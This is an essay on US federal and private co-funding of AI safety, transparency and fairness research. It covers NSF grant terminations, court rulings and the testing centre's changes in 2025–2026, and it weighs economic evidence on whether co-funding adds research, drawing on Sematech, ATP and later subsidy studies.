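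Fairness researchers usually use "bias" to mean unequal error, such as a diagnostic model that misses more tumours in women, while the administration mostly uses it to mean political slant in what a chatbot tells its users. The two meanings can conflict. For example, if a developer adjusts an image generator to show a wider mix of people when someone asks for a picture of a judge, a fairness researcher may see the change as a correction, while the administration may see it as a distortion.

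The administration's argument is stronger where researchers disagree about what is fair. Choosing between statistical parity and calibration, for example, is partly a political judgement, and a government might reasonably not want a grant panel to make it. But the argument is weak against research that only measures errors. A model that misses tumours in women is inaccurate, and a hospital would want to know that whatever its views on diversity programmes.

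Critics have objected at least as much to how NSF ended the grants. In a lawsuit filed on 18 June 2025, Democracy Forward (2025), a legal group, argued that Congress had instructed NSF to widen participation in science and that the agency could not simply stop doing so. NSF gave the researchers no notice and did not accuse them of breaking any rule. It justified the terminations with a stock phrase about grants that "no longer effectuate the program goals or agency priorities".

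### What the courts and Congress restored

Researchers got their best result in California, where a federal court on 23 June 2025 ordered NSF to reinstate grants to University of California researchers that the agency had terminated by form letter. NSF restored 114 awards at 45 institutions within a week but kept the original end dates, so the researchers had to apply for extra time.

Other rulings left grant terminations in place. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let NIH's grant terminations stand for the time being, because a majority thought such claims probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but generally cannot order an agency to restart a project. The next month a judge in Washington declined to make NSF restore the grants at issue in Democracy Forward's case while the case continued.

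Even the California order did not protect everyone it covered. According to Grant Witness, NSF suspended 18 grants at Berkeley in April 2026, including two that it had terminated in 2025 and then restored under the order. A suspension is not a final action, so it does not appear in public grant records. An indefinitely suspended grant therefore still looks active, even though the researcher cannot use it to pay students.

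Congress protected NSF's total budget for fiscal 2026 much better than it protected particular projects. The White House asked for $3.9 billion, a cut of about 55 percent. According to Granted AI, Congress provided $8.75 billion in a bill signed on 23 January 2026, only 3.4 percent less than in 2024. But NSF decides how to divide most of that money, so fairness research can lose its funding even when the agency's budget hardly changes.

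The AI Safety Institute, the government's AI testing centre, was more exposed to policy changes because no statute established it. A 2024 Senate bill would have done so, but it lapsed at the end of that Congress, which left the administration free to rename the institute and change its purpose.

### The AI Action Plan and research since July 2025

Some safety research fared better on paper. In America's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, the White House acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes it risky to use in defence. It recommended a programme led by DARPA, with NSF and the Commerce Department's testing centre, on three subjects:

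- interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model
- control, or ways of keeping an AI system within limits even if it misbehaves
- robustness against people who deliberately try to make a system fail

The White House also wanted agencies to organise events where academics would test AI systems for transparency and security flaws. In the same plan, it told NIST to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risk. The plan therefore supported research on safety and transparency but moved away from research on fairness.

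It is unclear how much money followed. No agency appears to have announced awards under the DARPA programme. The White House promised to prioritise these subjects in a new national research plan, but the plan had not appeared by mid-2026.

NSF announced $100 million for five AI institutes six days after the plan came out, with Capital One and Intel as partners. The institutes receive about $4 million a year each, according to *NSF Announces $100M for AI Research Institutes* (Griffin, 2026), and their subjects include materials science, education and the foundations of machine learning. One, led by Brown University, is developing AI assistants that people can trust in sensitive settings such as mental health care. NSF must have started choosing the institutes well before July, so they show what it was still willing to fund rather than any effect of the plan.

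The priorities of the testing centre, then called CAISI, moved a long way. In March 2026 NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for it:

1. spreading the use of AI through the American economy
2. encouraging other countries to adopt American AI
3. following the competition with China
4. helping companies deploy American AI securely
5. protecting American AI from adversaries

Only the last two are close to safety research. NIST joined the Genesis Mission that August through its centres for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026).

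#### An institute that changed its wording

TRAILS, the trustworthy AI institute that NSF and NIST fund, continued to operate. When TRAILS began in 2023, NIST said the institute aimed to make AI development attentive to ethics, human rights and communities "whose voices have been marginalized". By July 2025, TRAILS (2025) was saying that it aimed to encourage innovation and competitiveness through science focused on human rights and "human flourishing".

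In August 2026 the institute awarded just over $515,000 to five projects, including one on safer drones and one on how people express trust in AI (Ventsias, 2026). These subjects would also have fitted the 2023 description. The institute may have changed only how it presents itself, or its researchers may have stopped proposing work that could attract attention in Washington. Comparing the projects in its four rounds of small grants could help test these explanations, but it would miss proposals that nobody wrote.

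### The testing centre in late 2026

The centre, which became CAISSI that autumn, receives $10 million a year. Its British counterpart gets about eight times as much, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. NSF's five new institutes together receive about $10 million in six months.

The centre's new director lasted only days in April 2026, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since been acting director. The centre had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began to ask why.

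In October the administration planned to transfer three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed the plan from The Information, along with an official's explanation that the centre had coordinated poorly with decision-makers while it was in the Commerce Department. By November, two former officials told the Associated Press, CAISSI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

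Some critics fear the White House will soften or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, wants nonpartisan experts to do this work. Others think the centre could gain influence, and perhaps a larger budget, from being closer to the president. OpenAI had already asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

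The timing somewhat weakens the hopeful reading. The commerce secretary invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre in April, so the White House was involved for months before Congress noticed that the reports had stopped. This doesn't prove that either man stopped them. The centre was also losing leaders at the time, and a small office in that position might publish little no matter who managed it. New public reports, especially unflattering ones about American models, would be good evidence that the centre had kept its independence. A larger budget would only show that the centre was prominent.

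Companies also have a stake in this, because a CAISSI test is worth less to a developer if the public never sees the result or suspects that the White House edited it.

### Whether private money protected any project

There appears to be no public case of a private partner continuing a project on AI safety, transparency or fairness after its federal partner withdrew. This is partly because NSF and Amazon announced their last joint awards in 2022, so most of those projects were probably finished or nearly finished when the terminations began.

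The legal form of a partnership also limits a private partner's ability to keep research funded when the government withdraws. Foundations contributed to NSF's ReDDDoT programme through gifts to the agency. If NSF terminated a ReDDDoT award, the researchers would lose the foundations' money along with the government's, and a foundation that wanted to help would have to make a new grant. It is unclear whether any of the teams NSF announced lost an award, but comparing NSF's list with Grant Witness's data could help establish this.

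Split funding offers more protection, because the company has its own agreement with the university. New York University's fairness project, for example, had $625,000 from NSF and $375,000 from Amazon. If NSF had stopped paying halfway through, $187,500 of Amazon's money would have remained, assuming that both partners paid at an even rate and that Amazon's gift did not depend on the NSF grant. That might pay for one doctoral student for a couple of years, but it would not pay for the whole team.

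Perhaps the closest real case is AI2ES, a group of seven universities led by the University of Oklahoma that studied trustworthy AI for weather and climate. It was one of NSF's first AI institutes, with about $20 million over five years. NSF did not renew it in 2025 and gave no clear reason. The institute's director, Amy McGovern, said the decision "destroys AI2ES", according to FedScoop's *An AI weather lab lost NSF funding*. The institute got an extra year to spend its remaining grant money, but FedScoop mentioned no company or foundation offering to replace the lost funding. Alan Gerard, a retired government meteorologist, expected weather forecasters to rely more on private companies' AI.

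Private partners might also protect a project earlier on, if an agency hesitates to cut something that a well-known company supports. NSF still welcomed new partnerships in its 2025 guidance, and the institutes it announced with Capital One and Intel fit that idea. But TRAILS survived on federal money alone, and ReDDDoT has had no second call even though five foundations backed it. The subject of the research may have mattered more than who else funded it.

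## Whether co-funding adds research or replaces it

Suppose an agency and a company each put $10 million into a joint programme on AI safety. Without the partnership, the agency would still have spent $10 million on the subject, and the company would have spent $6 million. The partners can announce a $20 million programme with a leverage ratio of 1, but they have added only $4 million of research, which is the programme's additionality.

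Unlike the leverage ratio, additionality depends on what each partner would have done without the other, so the same $20 million programme could have quite different effects:

| What each would have spent on AI safety alone | Leverage ratio | Spending added to AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Agency $10 million, company $6 million | 1 | $4 million |
| Agency $10 million, company nothing | 1 | $10 million |
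| Agency nothing, company $6 million | 1 | $14 million |
| Agency $10 million, company $12 million | 1 | −$2 million |

In the third row, the agency has moved $10 million from other subjects, so science as a whole gains only $4 million. In the last row, the company has used the partnership to save money.

The Allen Institute's open models had about three times the leverage ratio of NSF's safety programme with Open Philanthropy, but this doesn't show which partnership added more research. Open Philanthropy already funded AI safety, so some of its $5 million might have reached similar researchers without NSF. Nvidia might also have given equipment to the Allen Institute, or to someone else, without NSF.

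Spending is an imperfect measure of research, too. *The impact of R&D policies* (Fornaro, 2026), a review of studies of research subsidies and tax credits, treats effects on spending separately from effects on results such as patents and productivity. If two companies each develop the same safety test, they spend twice as much as they would if they shared one, and the public is no safer.

### Why companies might underinvest

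Six developers might all need a reliable way to test whether an AI agent will leak passwords. Say the test would cost $6 million to develop and would be worth $2 million to each of them. It would be worth $12 million to the group, but no developer would pay for it alone. They could split the cost, but each would be better off if the other five paid. If an agency offers to cover $4.5 million, a single developer has reason to pay the remaining $1.5 million, and all six get the test.

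Spillovers are benefits that reach people who did not pay for them. Safety research has large spillovers when researchers publish it, as NSF requires. In *Leveraging Research and Development*, Feldman and Kelley give two reasons besides spillovers why companies pass up worthwhile projects. The project may be too likely to fail, or the company may lack some of the necessary skills and find it expensive to set up a partnership with someone who has them. A public contribution reduces the company's cost and can raise the expected return above the minimum its managers will accept.

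But cooperation does not always increase research. *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang 2003) reviews theoretical work in which companies that set their research budgets jointly spend more than they would separately if spillovers are large, and less if spillovers are small. When spillovers are small, much of the benefit of a company's research comes from taking business from its rivals, and companies that cooperate can agree to do less research.

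In these models, the terms of the agreement also affect how much useful research companies do. They do the most when they share all their results and commit to their contributions together, and the least when they share results but each decides how much to contribute, because each can rely on the others. NIST's AI consortium is close to the second arrangement, since its members work together but mostly choose how much staff time to give. However, the models usually assume that every company joins and that the government pays nothing, so they are only a rough guide.

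### Three objections

Companies may use public money to replace their own research spending, which economists call crowding out. A company that sells AI agents to banks would lose those customers if the agents leaked passwords, so it would pay for some security research even without NSF funding.

Agencies may also end up following companies' priorities. The Defense Department paid nearly half the cost of Sematech, a semiconductor research consortium, but the member companies planned and oversaw its research, according to *Federal Research* (1992), a report from GAO, Congress's audit office. In *Assessing the Success of Dual Use Programs*, Benzmiller (2011) treats Sematech as an example of a wider shift in federal policy from research for agencies' own missions to commercial research. To match a company's money for research on one subject, an agency might drop a study on another subject that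 no company would support. Total spending would rise, so a calculation of additionality in dollars would miss the loss of that study.

Coordination also takes time and money. NSF and Amazon talked for more than a year before they announced any grants. Applicants spend money too. Feldman and Kelley studied the 1998 round of the Advanced Technology Program (ATP), through which NIST shared the cost of industrial research, and found that companies spent between $2,000 and $300,000 on a proposal, with a median of $15,000. Four-fifths of the 741 companies that applied won nothing. If the average was close to the median, the applicants spent about $11 million in total. Any competition has such costs, so only the extra work of dealing with two sponsors counts against co-funding.

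### What Sematech did to its members' spending

Fourteen American chip makers founded Sematech in 1987, after Japanese companies had taken much of their market. Its budget was about $200 million a year, of which the Defense Department paid just under half, so its leverage ratio was slightly above 1. Members paid 1 percent of their semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with $50 million in sales therefore paid 2 percent, and one with $3 billion paid half a percent.

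Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, considered two accounts of what the Sematech consortium did. On the "commitment" account, it made companies pay for research that each would otherwise have left to the others. Members' total research spending, including their payments to Sematech, would then rise by up to 1 percent of sales, or about $100 million a year. On the "sharing" account, members did together research that each had been doing separately, so their total spending would fall.

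They expressed the useful research available to a member as

RE = RI + (1 + λ) × θ × RS

Here RI is the member's own research, RS is the total that all members paid into Sematech, and λ is the government's matching rate, which was about 1. θ is how useful a dollar of Sematech's research is to the member, compared with a dollar of its own.

Suppose Sematech has 14 identical members and each pays in 1 percent of its sales. RS then equals 14 percent of one member's sales, and the government's money doubles that to 28 percent. If θ is 0.1, each member gets useful research worth 2.8 percent of its sales. It can cut its own research by that amount and still know as much as before, which saves it 1.8 percent of sales after its 1 percent payment to Sematech.

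This calculation assumes that Sematech's research was a perfect substitute for the members' own. Irwin and Klenow estimated the actual effect using data from 1970 to 1993 on 71 companies, including six of the 14 founding members. They compared members' research spending, as a share of sales, with that of non-members. They allowed for each company's usual spending, its spending the year before, its age and changes across the industry.

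In Irwin and Klenow's main estimates, Sematech membership reduced research spending as a share of sales by between 1.0 and 1.8 percentage points. In 1991 the members in the sample spent $2.2 billion on research, or 10.6 percent of sales. Adding back 1.4 points gives 12 percent, or about $2.5 billion. Irwin and Klenow estimated that Sematech had cut members' spending by about $300 million a year, or 9 percent of the industry's research. That figure already includes the members' payments to Sematech, so even with the government's $100 million, combined private and public spending would have been about $200 million lower.

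They also asked all 14 current and former members about their budgets, and five replied. Three said their payments to Sematech came out of an unchanged research budget, and two said Sematech had let them spend less.

#### The dispute over the estimate

Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data but could not reproduce many of the published results. They found that the results for research as a share of sales and research as a share of assets had been swapped. One reported reduction of 1.04 percentage points should have been 0.01. Twelve of the 71 companies were not directly involved in making or designing semiconductors.

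Flamm and Wang added 46 companies and extended the data to 1998, but the margins of error remained wide and the estimates changed with the choice of companies and years. They still thought the data suggested that Sematech had somewhat reduced its members' research spending. Irwin and Klenow's finding that Sematech reduced this spending is therefore more credible than their estimate that the reduction was $300 million.

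The two pairs of economists disagree more sharply about what a reduction would mean. Irwin and Klenow saw it as efficient, because members had acquired the same knowledge for less money. They also thought it weakened the case for a subsidy, since companies have a strong incentive to share costs without one. Flamm and Wang replied that research can be worth more to society than to the company paying for it even when none of the knowledge spreads to others, because an inventor usually cannot charge every customer the full value of an invention.

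They also questioned the assumption that shared research replaces a company's own. Suppose two companies must each complete the same three preliminary projects before developing different products. If they split the cost of that work, a product that neither could afford before may become worth developing, and total research may rise. A shared method for testing AI agents could have this effect if it reduced what each developer spends to study its own agents' faults.

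*Estimating the Benefits from Collaboration* (Link et al., 1996) calculated Sematech members' returns on a sample of projects but did not estimate the effect on their research budgets. John Horrigan's 1996 dissertation, which Flamm and Wang summarise, tracked share prices after Sematech announced technical advances. Members that both made chips and used them in their own products gained. Some non-members seemed to gain too, a sign of spillovers.

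Federal funding ended in 1996, and the member companies then paid more than they had before, so they must have found the research valuable. The increase also suggests that by then the government was paying for research the companies would have funded themselves, although they might never have started it without the subsidy.

### What happened to projects that lost

GAO's *Measuring Performance* (1996) took a more direct approach to ATP, the NIST programme, by surveying the 89 winners from its first four years and 34 "near winners", whose proposals had also received the top ratings but had not won funding. All 123 responded. Six of the near winners won funding in a later round, which left 28.

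Half of those 28 continued with other funding, but 13 of these 14 projects ran later than planned. ATP therefore seems to have made about half of its projects possible and brought most of the rest forward. The winners answered similarly. Forty percent said they would, or probably would, have gone ahead anyway, 44 percent said they would not, and the others were unsure.

The best predictor of whether near winners went ahead with their projects was whether they had started work before applying. Of those who had, 12 of 14 went ahead, compared with two of the 14 who had not. An agency could use this to choose projects that need its money, although applicants might learn to delay starting work.

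Feldman and Kelley's survey of the 1998 round makes ATP look more effective. A year after applying, 62 percent of the unsuccessful companies had not begun any part of the project, and only 5 percent were proceeding at about the planned scale. But this group included companies with weaker proposals and companies that had since closed. The companies also knew that ATP had sponsored the survey, and most of the unsuccessful ones expected to apply again, so they had a reason to say they needed the money. GAO's comparison is fairer because its two groups had similar ratings.

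By September 2004, ATP had funded 768 projects at a cost of about $2.3 billion. GAO still thought it might be impossible for the programme to avoid paying for research that companies would have done in the same period anyway.

### NSF's industry-university centres

Industry-University Cooperative Research Centers are small academic centres that depend on company support, and some are also backed by NSF. They resemble the AI programmes more than Sematech does, because university researchers do much of the work. *Industry-University Cooperative Research Centers* (Adams, Chiang and Starkey, 2000) examines the research laboratories of member companies.

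Membership in a centre was associated with about 2 percent more research spending and patenting in a company's laboratory. For a laboratory with a $50 million budget, the extra spending would be $1 million a year. The increases were larger for NSF's centres but not always statistically significant, so they are only weak evidence that joining a centre leads a company to do more research.

The links with universities were clearer. Laboratories that belonged to a centre relied more on professors as consultants, wrote more papers with them and hired more of their graduate students. NSF offers companies much the same benefits when it looks for partners in AI. However, Adams and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of membership from the way companies and centres choose each other; for example, a laboratory that already hires many graduates has more reason to join.

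### Comparisons at the funding line

More recent studies reduce this problem by comparing applicants who barely won with those who barely lost. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. If reviewers score proposals out of 100 and the money runs out at 80, a company with 81 is probably much like one with 79, so a later difference in their research spending probably comes from the grant.

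Bajgar and Srholec (2025), in *Crowding in or crowding out?*, used this design to study a large subsidy programme for business research in the Czech Republic. Subsidies increased research spending in small and medium-sized companies but not in large ones. A conference poster of the same title reports about 2.5 units of additional research spending for each unit of subsidy in the smaller companies. The data covered 1,183 company-project combinations from 2007 to 2021, a much better basis for an estimate than GAO's 28 near winners.

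Small companies often can't pay for good projects, whereas large companies can usually fund the projects they want. Pless's *Are "Complementary Policies" Substitutes?* (2020) found that a more generous tax credit in the United Kingdom made grants more effective for small companies but acted as a substitute for grants for larger ones. The type of work may matter too. *Direct and Cross-Scheme Effects in a Research and Development Subsidy Program*, by Hottenrott, Lopes-Bento and Veugelers, found that Belgian research grants raised companies' own spending on research more than development grants raised their spending on development.

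A grant could also help by showing other investors that experts approve of a project. Feldman and Kelley found signs of this in ATP, where 73 percent of winners who sought more funding found some, compared with 33 percent of losers. Santoleri et al. tested the idea with a European programme that ranked small companies for grants of up to €2.5 million. The published version, *The causal effects of R&D grants* (2024), reports that companies given only a "quality stamp", without the money, did no better afterwards. An agency that wants more AI safety research should probably not expect its approval to replace a grant.

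### Why AI safety and fairness may be different

Sematech's members all wanted to make chips better and more cheaply. About 80 percent of the consortium's research money went to projects meant to give usable results within one to three years, according to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*. Irwin and Klenow report that Intel believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better production, in return for paying about $17 million a year.

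A company that pays for a fairness study may learn that its face recognition software fails more often for darker-skinned people. It then has to fix the product, and it may lose customers or face a lawsuit. The company has little reason to fund such a study alone, so a partnership that produces one probably adds a great deal, but the company has little reason to join that partnership either. It will more readily share the cost of research on password leaks, which it needs to prevent anyway. Companies may therefore be most willing to co-fund research that they would have paid for themselves.

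In the Czech programme and ATP, companies received public money for their own research, and the main worry was that they would use it to replace their own spending. In NSF's AI programmes, the money went to universities instead. A professor cannot normally replace a lost $1 million grant from university funds, so more of the rejected projects might stop. Crowding out is more likely at the co-funding company, which might pay for a joint programme by cutting its other gifts to universities or its own safety team's budget. Such a cut would not show up in a study of the professors who won grants.

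The effect of co-funding also depends on the number of qualified researchers. A new programme that hires people already working on AI safety may move research from one employer to another without adding much. The Alignment Project received 800 applications, which suggests that many people want to do this work, but the total doesn't show how many of them could do it well or were already doing it.

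### How to measure additionality in AI

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of additionality for any co-funded programme on AI safety, transparency or fairness. A comparison at the funding line could provide one for the grants themselves:

1. NSF gives an evaluator the reviewers' ratings of every proposal to its fairness and safety programmes, in confidence.
2. The evaluator picks out the proposals nearest the line and checks that the winners and losers had similar publication records, budgets and subjects before the decision.
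3. Three or four years after the decision, the evaluator finds out which teams did the work they had proposed, when they did it and who paid.
4. Experts who do not know which teams won compare the finished papers and software with the original proposals.

NSF's programme officers can recommend a proposal over one with slightly better ratings, so no exact rating separates funded proposals from rejected ones. An evaluator would have to find the range of ratings in which the chance of funding rises steeply. In future programmes, an agency could avoid this problem by drawing lots among the proposals that its reviewers consider equally good.

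Small sample size is a more serious obstacle. The Amazon programme made only 34 awards. If the evaluator found 20 applicants who narrowly missed an award, and half had done the work anyway, the 95 percent confidence interval for that share would run from about 28 to 72 percent. Adding the safety programme and the 41 teams that the Alignment Project shortlisted and then rejected would narrow the interval, though the three programmes funded quite different research.

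Even a precise answer would show only what a grant adds for the team that receives it, and the agency might have funded the same grant without the company. In the $20 million programme, the partners contributed $4 million of new money. If half of the projects would have found other funding, that $4 million would have added only about $2 million of research by the winning teams. The effect on the field could be larger, because the other funders could then support other teams.

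To measure whether co-funding adds to a company's research spending, an evaluator would need the company's spending on safety research and university gifts for several years before and after it joined, and the same figures for similar companies that did not join. Few companies are large enough to make a good comparison, and they rarely publish such figures. It would be simpler for the agency to ask the company what it plans to spend on the subject on its own, before they discuss any amounts. The company could understate the figure to look more generous, so the agency should also ask for the previous three years' spending and publish both when the programme ends.
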